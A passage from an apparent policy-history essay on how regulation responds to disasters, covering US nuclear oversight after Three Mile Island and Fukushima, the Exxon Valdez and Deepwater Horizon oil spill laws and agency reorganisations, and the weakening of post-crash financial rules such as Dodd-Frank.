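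Output also improved. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the NRC, reports that American plants ran at just over 60 per cent of capacity in the 1980s, behind those in France, Japan and Germany. By 2000 they had begun to exceed 90 per cent. An increase from 60 to 90 per cent means 50 per cent more electricity from the same reactors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tighter supervision simply crippled the industry.

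Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not cause the collapse in orders, although people often blame it. The last orders of that era date from 1978, before the post-1979 rules that utilities have described as a burden. Construction costs had begun to rise steeply in the 1970s. The average wait for a construction licence had grown from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, and a court ruling on environmental reviews then added about two years.

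The accident delayed the completion of some unfinished plants. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. One reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania took six years from construction permit to operating licence, and its twin, permitted in 1974, took thirteen. Some utilities cancelled their projects. But the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980, so the new rules did not amount to a ban.

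### Twenty years of complaints

Geiger (2026) notes in *The transformation of the NRC* that President Reagan restored Hendrie as NRC chairman in March 1981, which observers took as a reaction to slow licensing after the accident. Enforcement nevertheless became stricter. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

Plant operators complained as early as 1981 that constant new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running plants safely. A 1994 study commissioned by utilities found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. The industry was not a neutral judge, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1997 that strict enforcement of every requirement had drawn attention to matters of little importance for safety. That same year, however, Congress's auditors faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance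 at some plants.

In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. The NRC replaced its inspection system in 2000 with one that graded problems by their effect on the risk of an accident. The industry praised the new system, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had long criticised the NRC. The change looks more like the repair work that Peters and Hogwood described than a retreat from the lessons of 1979, even though the NRC needed a budget threat to complete it.

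### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986 was far worse than Three Mile Island, but it changed American rules much less. The Soviet reactor had a different design and no containment building, so the industry could argue that the same accident could not happen in the United States. The NRC later concluded that its rules needed no immediate changes. Public opinion did shift, and in a May 1986 poll 78 per cent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants.

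West Germany created a federal environment ministry within weeks, and the Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a policy of abandoning nuclear power. They could not put it into law until 2002, when they were governing with the Greens. Japan continued to build reactors.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of them melted down. Germany responded most drastically, although it faced no comparable tsunami risk. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months before, but it ordered the oldest to shut down, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all of them by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023.

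Japan's safety regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the one Congress ended in the United States in 1974. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with an independent authority and required every reactor to pass new safety standards before restarting. The first reactor restarted in 2015. In 2025 the government dropped its stated aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible.

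The size of the danger does not easily explain the differences. Germany had a well-organised anti-nuclear movement and a 2002 closure law that it could largely revive, whereas Japan had few domestic fuels and many idle reactors. Kingdon's politics stream and the availability of ready proposals explain more of the variation than the accident does.

In the United States, an NRC task force made twelve main recommendations in July 2011. The commissioners did not adopt the first, which was to replace a patchwork of rules for extreme accidents with a coherent system, but they acted on several narrower ones. In March 2012 they ordered plants to acquire portable pumps and generators, to monitor the water in their spent-fuel pools and, at reactors resembling those at Fukushima, to improve the vents. They also told utilities to recalculate the floods and earthquakes their sites might face.

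NRC staff then drafted a permanent rule that would have made plants protect the emergency equipment against those recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The final rule made the portable equipment a permanent requirement but left the NRC to deal with the new hazard estimates plant by plant. The majority thought that existing rules gave adequate protection and that a general requirement was unjustified. The dissenters objected that equipment meant for use in a flood should be able to withstand the flooding that experts now expected.

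Almost eight years after Fukushima, the NRC was shrinking because an expected wave of new reactors had not arrived. Its extra safety reviews had been tapering off since about 2014, as Longstreth and colleagues describe. The reform followed fairly closely the cycle that Downs described, although the pumps and generators remained in place.

### The NRC from 2024 to 2026

By the 2020s both parties supported nuclear power, and demand for electricity was rising. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to adopt a mission that would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. Under its new mission statement, from January 2025, the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of the technology.

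President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". The order required the agency to completely rewrite its regulations within 18 months, decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and set new radiation limits (POWER, *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026).

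The White House said the orders it issued that day would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later, Trump became the first president to dismiss a sitting commissioner, Christopher Hanson. The Supreme Court has since affirmed that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Geiger also reports that the NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during 2025. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Bradley Crowell, one of the remaining commissioners, told Congress that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

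Some of the changes in 2026 did not come from the order. In March, the NRC completed a new licensing route for advanced reactors to carry out a 2019 law. Its April rule exempting additional routine decisions from environmental assessment began as a 2024 proposal, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026).

The order's own results came mainly in the autumn. In October the NRC let companies reuse test data from military and Department of Energy reactors, but promised to continue its independent reviews. In November it set strict deadlines for hearings where opponents contest a licence. It dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.

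Two weeks later the NRC published a rule to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that dates from the 1950s. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would lose its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its power to propose a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change was due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC received serious objections first. The Kemeny Commission had wanted a stronger committee. Removing the committee's right to a reply is especially hard to justify given Davis-Besse, where the problem was that experts could raise a danger and get no answer.

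### Overreaction or learning

Critics of the response to Three Mile Island argue that the United States made a useful technology too expensive because of an accident that hurt almost nobody. Coal or gas often supplied the electricity that reactors did not, and the people killed by the resulting air pollution are as hard to identify as Peltzman's patients who never received a drug. The executive order makes a version of this argument when it faults the NRC for ignoring the risks of other energy sources.

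Some nuclear regulations cost more than they were worth, and the NRC's inspector general said much the same about enforcement in the 1990s. But regulation after Three Mile Island is a weak explanation for why the country stopped building reactors, because new orders had stopped before the accident. Interest revived in the 2000s, and utilities applied to build 28 new reactors. Most of those plans failed because cheap shale gas and a recession made them unattractive, although Longstreth and colleagues also blame security upgrades and regulatory practices for added costs and delays.

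Defenders of the reforms can point out that American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. If each reactor had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of having none over that period would have been about 2 per cent. The risk was therefore probably lower, but the record cannot show how much the reforms reduced it, or whether they prevented any particular accident.

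The case for learning is strongest for existing plants. Training operators and sharing reports of malfunctions directly addressed the causes of the accident, and those plants later became safer and more productive. For new plants, the added requirements probably raised costs, though the amount is still disputed.

The recent cuts will be hard to judge for the same reason. A rise in unplanned shutdowns or serious events would be an early sign that the cuts had gone too far. But a regulator that has lost its most experienced engineers could miss a rare design flaw for years without any change in the number of shutdowns or events.

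## Why Exxon Valdez produced a law and Deepwater Horizon mostly did not

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could impose most of the new requirements itself, and later commissioners could relax them the same way. Two oil spills allow a closer comparison of what Congress and officials acting alone do after a disaster. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 250,000 barrels of oil in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress unanimously approved a major law the following year. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the damaged well released roughly 20 times as much oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Three years later Congress had not tightened the rules on drilling.

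### Fourteen years of failed bills

Congress first made spillers liable for cleanup costs in 1970, after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* polluted British and French coasts and an offshore well blew out near Santa Barbara, California. It set low limits on that liability and created a cleanup fund that was supposed to hold $35 million but never did. In June 1989 the fund had $7.3 million left, while Exxon had already spent more than $200 million in Alaska.

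*Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) describes the long attempt to replace this system. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, chaired the House committee on merchant shipping and had co-sponsored the first comprehensive bill in 1975. The House passed a bill in five different Congresses and the Senate passed one twice, but the two chambers never agreed on a text.

They mainly disagreed about preemption, or whether federal law would override the states' own liability laws and cleanup funds. Jones wanted a single national system that would pay victims quickly and give companies predictable rules. Senator George Mitchell of Maine led the opposition, and the bill he introduced in 1986 left state law in place.

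Several large spills during these years did not break the deadlock. The *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket in 1976, and the *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off France in 1978. Ixtoc I, a well off Mexico, leaked at least 125 million gallons from June 1979, more than ten times what the *Exxon Valdez* later spilled. In 1980 supporters attached the oil provisions to a bill on toxic waste, which had become the more urgent issue after the Love Canal disaster in New York. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions, and the toxic waste law took over the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund". Downs had described how a newer problem can displace an older one in this way.

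One part of the plan became law in 1986, when Congress enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for a spill fund. The tax would start only if Congress also passed the rest of the legislation, and Congress later extended the deadline for passing it to the end of 1990. NOAA, the federal ocean agency, records that Jones introduced his latest bill on 16 March 1989, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound.

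### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

Both houses of Congress had passed their own versions of the Oil Pollution Act by November 1989. The houses needed another nine months to reconcile the two versions, according to *1990*, a history by Alyeska Pipeline, the company that runs the Alaskan pipeline. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill.

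The final text did not preempt state laws, so Jones lost the dispute he had been in since 1975. The arguments for and against preemption had hardly changed since then. The spill probably mattered because it made both sides less willing to go on without a law.

Jones describes the earlier bills almost entirely in terms of who should pay after a spill. The 1990 Act also tried to prevent spills by requiring shippers to replace single-hull tankers with double-hull ones on a fixed timetable, with more time for smaller ships. Like the elixir deaths in 1937, the *Exxon Valdez* spill seems to have led Congress to add an important requirement to an old bill.

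The main parts of the Act did not need continued public attention to work:

- A double hull protects a tanker on every voyage, whether or not an inspector is aboard. Once owners had replaced their ships, a later government could not easily reverse the change.
- Owners of large tankers became liable for at least $1,200 per gross ton, according to Environment Hawai`i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. The previous limit was $150, so owners and their insurers had much more reason to avoid accidents.
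- A levy on oil paid for a fund that could cover cleanup and compensation without waiting for Congress to vote money after each spill. This was the least secure part, because Congress could let the levy lapse.

The Congressional Research Service (2010) found that the number and volume of spills in American waters fell between 1973 and 2007, in some cases dramatically. It credited *Exxon Valdez* with a large role in prompting the actions that reduced the volume. But the figures start long before the Act, so they can't show how much of the decline the Act caused.

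The Act also contained a compromise that later caused trouble, a $75 million limit on a company's liability for damages from an offshore drilling spill. In *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010), Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalls that Bush threatened to veto a bill without a cap. Taylor had heard from people in the industry that smaller drilling companies lobbied for the cap.

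### The blowout in 2010

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo for BP when the rig exploded on 20 April 2010. Oil flowed until mid-July, and the government's commission estimated that about 4.9 million barrels spilled. According to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, that was more than 40 times what drilling in federal waters had spilled in the previous 35 years.

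President Obama appointed the commission in May. In *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, its co-chairs, Graham and Reilly (2011), described a series of mistakes. The cement meant to seal the bottom of the well had a flawed design. A pressure test revealed the problem, but workers judged the test a success. The crew then removed heavy drilling mud that would have helped keep oil and gas out of the well, and missed early signs that oil and gas were coming in. When the well blew out, the blowout preventer, a set of valves designed to close the well in an emergency, failed.

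The co-chairs traced most of these mistakes to poor management by BP, the cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. Many of the decisions that increased the risk had also saved the companies time and money. But no regulation specified how to carry out the pressure test or what counted as passing. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), also leased the seabed and collected the government's revenue from it. Political and industry pressure had often led the agency to put revenue and permits ahead of safety.

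The commission called the root causes "systemic" and warned that a blowout "might well recur" without significant reform (Los Angeles Times, 2011).

### What Congress did

The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have written the breakup of MMS into law. Senate Democratic leaders proposed removing the $75 million cap but postponed a vote until September. The Senate never took up the House bill.

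The commission published its final report in January 2011, after Republicans had won control of the House. It asked Congress to create an independent safety agency, funded by industry fees and led by a director whose fixed term would not coincide with any one president's, but Congress did not do so.

In April 2012 former commissioners gave the Obama administration a B for its response, the industry a C+ and Congress a D, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012). The main exception to Congress's inaction was the RESTORE Act, passed later that year, which sent 80 per cent of the Clean Water Act penalties from the spill to the Gulf Coast for restoration but did little to prevent another disaster. In 2013 the commissioners raised Congress's grade only to a D+, and Surfrider Foundation's *Congress Gets Poor Marks on Offshore Drilling Safety*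 (2013) notes that they criticised it for leaving the liability cap in place.

The Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 was worse than the Exxon Valdez spill by almost any measure, yet Congress did far less in response. A larger disaster does not necessarily lead to more extensive legislation.

### What officials did alone

MMS belonged to the Department of the Interior, which acted much faster than Congress. In May 2010 Interior suspended new deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order as too broad, so Interior issued a similar one, which lasted until October.

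In June Interior also sent companies a notice requiring their chief executives to certify the safety of their operations. The same court threw it out because officials had skipped the public comment period that new rules normally need. By then the department had put much of its content into an interim rule, which took effect in October and became final in 2012.

Another rule, also from October 2010, required companies to adopt plans for managing hazards and human error. MMS and the industry had worked on such plans since the early 1990s, and the agency had begun drafting a rule in 2006. The spill persuaded officials to make the plans mandatory. The executive branch already had a proposal ready, as Congress did in 1989.

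The oil industry also set up a safety centre modelled on INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, but placed it inside its own trade association. Efstathiou reports in *Panel Report Card* that by 2013 the former commissioners thought drilling had become safer, even though Congress had not tightened the law.

### Why the outcomes differed

A ready bill clearly helped in 1989. Years of negotiation had narrowed the disagreements, and Congress had already enacted the tax. In early 2010, the pending bills on MMS addressed a different problem, the government's poor record of collecting royalties, and some would have merged offices that reformers wanted to separate after the spill. But the House still passed a bill within about three months, so something other than the lack of a draft stopped Congress. Congress also had a ready bill during the spills of the late 1970s and did not enact it,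 which suggests that a ready bill is not enough by itself. Those spills were a weaker test, though, because they happened in foreign or international waters.

Party control also explains little. Democrats had majorities in both houses in 1989 and 2010, and in 2010 they held the presidency too. The parties' willingness to cooperate had changed more. Scott Segal, a lawyer who worked on the 1990 bill on behalf of barge operators, told Mulkern that both parties then had moderates who were interested in working together. Taylor said Bush wanted environmental achievements for his re-election campaign. In 2010 Republicans opposed removing the liability cap, and some Democrats from oil-producing states joined them.

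Liability divided Congress after both spills, but the first dispute was easier to settle. States kept their own laws, drilling companies got a cap on liability, and victims got a fund to compensate them. In 2010 the central question was whether to remove the cap, and opponents argued that this would drive smaller companies out of business. BP's promise to pay for all the damage from its spill probably made the change seem less urgent.

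The economy was also a stronger competing concern in 2010. Gallup found in April 1990 that Americans preferred protecting the environment to economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points. The 1990 figure may partly reflect the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but the change gave legislators much less reason to risk higher energy prices or lost jobs. Congress also faced elections in November 2010, whereas it had none in 1989 and could take its time.

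Carrigan shows how briefly the Gulf spill changed public opinion. In another Gallup question, energy production led environmental protection by 7 points in March 2010. The environment led by 16 points in May, but energy led again by 9 the following March. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. By August the number was approaching its usual level.

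Attention must have faded after *Exxon Valdez* as well, and the final bill received little coverage outside the trade press. But both houses had passed a bill within eight months, so negotiators had legislation to finish. More spills in 1989, in Narragansett Bay, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel, also reminded Congress of the problem.

It is harder to test whether the public's choice of culprit mattered. Exxon was easy to blame, yet Congress still passed a law for the whole industry. In 2010 people could blame BP and then MMS, and the commission found that the causes were systemic only after public interest had fallen. BP's payments and the breakup of MMS may have made a broad law seem less necessary.

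The most convincing explanation is that Congress had bipartisan support for a law and a compromise each side could accept in 1990, but had neither in 2010. This judgement rests on only two cases, and most of Mulkern's witnesses were recalling events from 20 years earlier.

### Whether the agency's structure was to blame

MMS was an easy agency to blame. In 2008, Interior's inspector general reported that some MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts, but those employees collected revenue and did not inspect rigs.

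A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS split into three bodies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) would handle leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would handle safety, and a third office would collect revenue. The split took almost a year and a half.

Carrigan argues that the reorganisation was largely symbolic. The revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff near the Gulf. After the split, BOEM and BSEE kept sharing a New Orleans office and computer system, and a senior official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to solve problems together.

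The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) puts more weight on the pressure to produce energy. Between 1996 and 2009, MMS staff testified at 41 congressional hearings, not counting budget hearings. Only one dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mostly about drilling on land. Congress, two presidents and much of the public wanted more offshore oil, so a differently organised agency would probably have faced the same pressure.

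This is a good argument against expecting much from reorganisation alone, but it does not show that separation was useless. The evidence that little had changed comes from government auditors in July 2012, less than a year after the split, so it can't show the later effects of separate budgets and directors. The commission also considered the conflict of interest real and wanted a more independent safety agency than the one Salazar created.

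Carrigan goes further and suggests that symbolic reform can be valuable, because it satisfies the demand for action without locking in policies that the public will soon stop wanting. This assumes that the opinions people held before the spill, and returned to a year later, were their true preferences. But they had formed those opinions during 35 years with very little spilled oil. They may have returned to them because they forgot the danger, rather than because they reconsidered it and decided to accept it.

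### The well control rule and the agencies since 2016

Interior issued its main rule on preventing blowouts, known as the well control rule, in 2016, six years after the explosion. The rule drew on recommendations from several investigations. BSEE weakened some of the rule's provisions in May 2019, under President Trump, and strengthened the rule in August 2023, under President Biden.

Officials cited experience both for relaxing the rule and for later tightening it. BSEE's *Regulatory Reform* says the agency's engineers drew on lessons from applying the original rule when they proposed relaxing it. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Takes Steps to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* attributes the later tightening to experience gained since 2019. Both revisions may have included sensible corrections, but their direction changed with the president.

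In 2025 the new interior secretary, Doug Burgum, issued an order calling for the 2023 rule to be suspended, revised or rescinded, according to BSEE (2025). The agency chose to revise it and published a proposal in February 2026. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) describes changes that would clarify reporting and recordkeeping. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* says the proposal would relax some requirements for well operators. In August the department also proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic.

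Burgum reversed most of the agency split as well. On 10 July 2026 he signed an order merging BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration, though revenue collection remained separate. The offshore industry's trade association had supported the plan, telling Rigzone that two overlapping agencies could cause delays and inconsistent decisions (*DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation two days before the order, warning that the merger could weaken oversight.

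The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the two bureaus duplicated management and computer systems, and that the main causes of the 2010 disaster lay with the companies. The commission also placed the main causes with the companies, but it found serious failures at MMS too. The order calls the safety rules adopted since 2010 "firmly established", although Interior was already proposing to change one of the most important.

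Executive action was easier to undo than the 1990 Act. One interior secretary split the agency by signing an order, and Burgum later recombined most of it the same way. The well control rule was somewhat harder to change, because officials had to publish each change and consider comments, but they still revised it twice in seven years. Repealing the Oil Pollution Act's double-hull requirement would have taken another act of Congress. Burgum would also have needed an act of Congress to recombine the agency if the Senate had passed the House bill in 2010.

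The merger may make little difference if Carrigan is right that the split did not change much. But his explanation of the original failure is still a reason to worry about the new agency. Interior says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, and *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Congress has mandated 30 more lease sales in the Gulf. Safety staff will again work for a director who also oversees leasing, at a time when both Congress and the president want more drilling.

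## Financial crashes, new rules and their later weakening

Financial regulation offers a longer record to study than the roughly fifteen years of offshore drilling rules since Deepwater Horizon, because crashes recur and Congress has responded to several of them with major laws. Coffee (2018) argues in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that these laws follow a three-century-old pattern, in which an angry public forces strict rules on the financial industry after a crash and the industry gradually gets many of them relaxed once the anger cools.

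Coffee's earliest example is the South Sea Company, whose share price collapsed in 1720. The British Parliament responded by banning new joint-stock companies that lacked a royal charter. The South Sea Company itself supported the ban because it would keep out competitors. The ban lasted until railway promoters needed to raise huge sums from investors.

### The laws of 1933 and 1934

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which mainly required companies to disclose information to investors. The Glass-Steagall Act, also from 1933, barred commercial banks from underwriting securities, which means buying new shares and bonds from companies to resell to investors. This removed a source of risk for banks and a conflict of interest.

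These laws survived largely untouched for about half a century. In the 1980s the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, loosened many of Glass-Steagall's restrictions, and regulators made it easier for companies to sell securities. Congress didn't repeal the separation of commercial and investment banking until 1999, well after regulators had weakened the banking rules. The Securities Act is still in force.

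A law's long survival doesn't prove that it works. The legal scholar Paul Mahoney argues that lax regulation was not a substantial cause of the Great Depression and that most of the resulting reforms were ineffective, according to the Cato Institute's page on his book *Wasting a Crisis*. He told the University of Virginia that one of the earlier reforms gave the big investment banks "exactly what they wanted". If so, some rules may have lasted because powerful firms benefited from them, as the South Sea Company expected to benefit from the 1720 ban.

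### Enron, WorldCom and the law of July 2002

Enron and WorldCom were highly regarded companies until investigators and journalists revealed accounting fraud and executives' self-dealing. Both went bankrupt. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the legal scholar Roberta Romano reconstructed how Congress responded. The paper became the best-known criticism of the resulting law.

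A House committee held its first hearing on Enron in December 2001, and the House passed a bill in April 2002. Reform then stalled in committee for months. The WorldCom scandal broke in the summer, as the stock market was falling and the November elections approaching. By the second week of July, senators were debating a tougher bill on the floor, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

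Political conditions had changed much more than knowledge of accounting. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in big business fell from 28 per cent in June 2001 to 20 per cent a year later. The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also weakened the accounting profession's influence. Republicans were generally more sympathetic to accountants and companies, but they dropped their own bill and backed the Democrats' version because they feared looking obstructive.

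Much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's content was older than the scandals. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 1990s, had spent years trying to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. He thought the fees gave them a reason to overlook bad accounting. In November 2000 he settled for a partial ban. The Act extended the ban to internal auditing and the design of financial information systems, which he had been forced to leave out.

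Other provisions got very little scrutiny. Both the House and Senate bills first required companies only to disclose loans to their executives. On 12 July, an amendment on the Senate floor replaced this requirement with a ban on such loans, without debate. The Enron scandal also helped a stalled campaign finance law pass that year, although nobody claimed that the company's political donations had caused its collapse.

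The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 resembles Kefauver's drug bill of 1962, in that a scandal revived proposals that specialists had written for other reasons. But the 2002 Act addressed its scandal more directly. Auditors had failed at Enron, and the Act created a public board to oversee auditors and required companies to disclose more about off-balance-sheet transactions. Romano's criticism concerns four other rules in the Act, which cover corporate governance.

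### The 2008 crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

The crisis of 2007 to 2009 began when American house prices fell and borrowers defaulted on subprime mortgages, which lenders had given to people with weak credit. Banks had turned these loans into complex securities and sold them around the world. Cioffi recounts in *After the fall* that major American banks quickly collapsed, panic spread internationally, and only enormous government bailouts stopped it.

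Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. It placed stricter requirements on large banks, limited their bets with their own money, told regulators to restrain bankers' bonuses, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It was 848 pages long, compared with 37 for Glass-Steagall, according to Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*.

Despite its length, the Act left most of the details to regulators. It required 400 sets of final rules and 87 studies, and agencies had missed 104 rule-writing deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano suggests that legislators delegate so much partly to avoid blame, since they can take credit for acting and later criticise the agency if a rule goes wrong.

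Congress had usually passed post-crisis financial laws with broad support from both parties, but Dodd-Frank passed on a party-line vote. Romano warned that if control of Congress and the presidency changed before agencies had finished writing the law's rules, they could end up carrying it out very differently.

### How the rules weaken

Coffee calls this rise and fall of regulation the regulatory sine curve. His explanation draws on *The Logic of Collective Action* by the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, cohesive groups usually outperform large, scattered ones in politics. A bank that could lose millions of dollars because of a rule will pay people to fight it. Millions of depositors and investors may together have more at stake, but each has too little to justify following a technical dispute for years.

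A crash temporarily overcomes this problem because voters become angry at the same time and politicians can win support by acting. Downs expected attention to fade because people get discouraged or bored. Coffee adds that the banks' lobbyists, who keep working after the anger subsides, take advantage of the public's inattention.

Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) summarizes his main article on the subject. It describes the decline of post-crash rules as equivocal implementation, then tepid enforcement, and finally erosion of the law itself. Dodd-Frank had gone through much of this by 2018.

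Coffee's clearest example from the rule-writing stage is bankers' bonuses. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. A banker who will receive millions this year for closing a deal has little reason to worry that it might fail later. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank told regulators to discourage pay that could lead to serious losses. Draft rules would have made the largest banks hold back up to 60 per cent of senior executives' incentive pay for as long as four years, so that the banks could recover it if the deals went bad.

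The banks objected to including traders, who might leave for unregulated hedge funds. The regulators' 2011 proposal would therefore have let each bank's board decide which employees below the top executives could cause it a serious loss. Regulators did not adopt even this version or another they circulated in 2016, and they abandoned the project after President Trump took office. Coffee considers this the most important defeat for the post-crisis reforms, and most of it happened under President Obama, who had signed the law.

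Dodd-Frank authorised the SEC to let shareholders put their own board candidates on a company's ballot. The Business Roundtable, a lobby for large companies, sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's rule because the agency had not adequately analysed its costs and benefits. Romano points out that the SEC had been working on the rule for more than a decade, so agencies were unlikely to do better with hundreds of rules to write on tight deadlines. Coffee thinks the rule might have encouraged risk-taking by giving shareholders more power to demand quick profits, so striking it down did not necessarily make the financial system less safe.

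The Volcker Rule, which bars banks from trading securities for their own profit, did not take effect until July 2015. Under the rule, regulators presumed that a bank was speculating if it held a security for less than 60 days. In 2018 they proposed dropping that presumption and broadening the exceptions for trades that hedge a risk or serve customers. Congress also exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

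New leadership at an agency or a drop in enforcement can greatly reduce a law's effect without any change to its text. The SEC brought 15 new actions against public companies in the first half of 2018, 67 per cent fewer than in the first half of 2017. President Trump put Mick Mulvaney in charge of the CFPB, which Mulvaney had called a "sick, sad joke". Mulvaney dismissed the agency's advisory committee after members complained that he would not meet them.

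Coffee offers several reasons why Dodd-Frank weakened within a decade, while the laws of the 1930s lasted about five decades. The crash of 1929 produced more vivid villains, and the reforms that followed more closely addressed what people blamed those villains for. Few voters have an opinion about how much capital a bank should hold, meaning how much of its funding should come from its owners rather than from borrowing. Almost everyone also likes easy credit, so banks could argue for looser rules by saying they would lead to more loans. Coffee thinks the popularity of easy credit also explains why Congress spared Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that financed mortgages. Romano also criticises the omission, but attributes it to the two companies' political influence.

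Europe acted more slowly than the United States after 2008, but by 2018 it had not undone its reforms in the way the United States had. Coffee suggests that lobbyists in Washington need only win over the president or the leaders of the dominant party, whereas no single party or election controls the European Union. He also acknowledges that Europe may simply have been at an earlier stage of the same cycle.

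This possibility shows a weakness in the theory, because if rules can take anywhere from a few years to half a century to decline, a law that is still intact can always count as one that has not declined yet. The sine curve is better at explaining how rules weaken than at predicting when. It also does not always return to where it started. Coffee himself says that the bank rules still in place in 2018 were clearly better than those before Dodd-Frank.

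The timing of these rule changes can also harm the economy. According to *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013), financial rules should be stricter in a boom and looser in a slump. Tightening them just after a crash can further reduce lending when businesses most need it. Yet governments usually adopt strict rules after the losses, and lobbyists get them loosened as the next boom develops.

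### The threshold for stricter supervision

Dodd-Frank applied its stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more capital and undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession or market crash. Coffee writes that almost everyone later agreed $50 billion was too low, because the failure of a bank that size would probably not endanger the whole financial system.

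In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in stages, with fairly broad support from both parties. About two dozen banks escaped the stricter regime. The change was less absolute than the new number suggests:

| Bank's assets | Treatment under the 2018 law |
|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | No longer subject to the stricter regime |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Periodic stress tests by supervisors, and the Federal Reserve may apply the stricter standards to individual banks |
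| $250 billion or more | Stricter regime continues |

Congress also stopped requiring banks with less than $250 billion in assets to run their own stress tests. Coffee expected the Federal Reserve to make little use of its remaining powers over banks in the middle group.

His main argument against the new threshold was based on Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender in the United States before the crisis. Countrywide was close to insolvency when Bank of America bought it and had to absorb billions of dollars in liabilities. Countrywide's assets at the time were between $50 billion and $250 billion. If Dodd-Frank had existed in 2006, stress tests might have revealed how exposed the company was. Under the 2018 law, a similar bank might again avoid close supervision.

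This shows that the $250 billion threshold may be too high, but not that $50 billion was right. A bank's size is a crude measure of danger, because several medium-sized banks that make the same mistake can fail together. Stress tests would have helped with Countrywide only if they had included a large fall in house prices.

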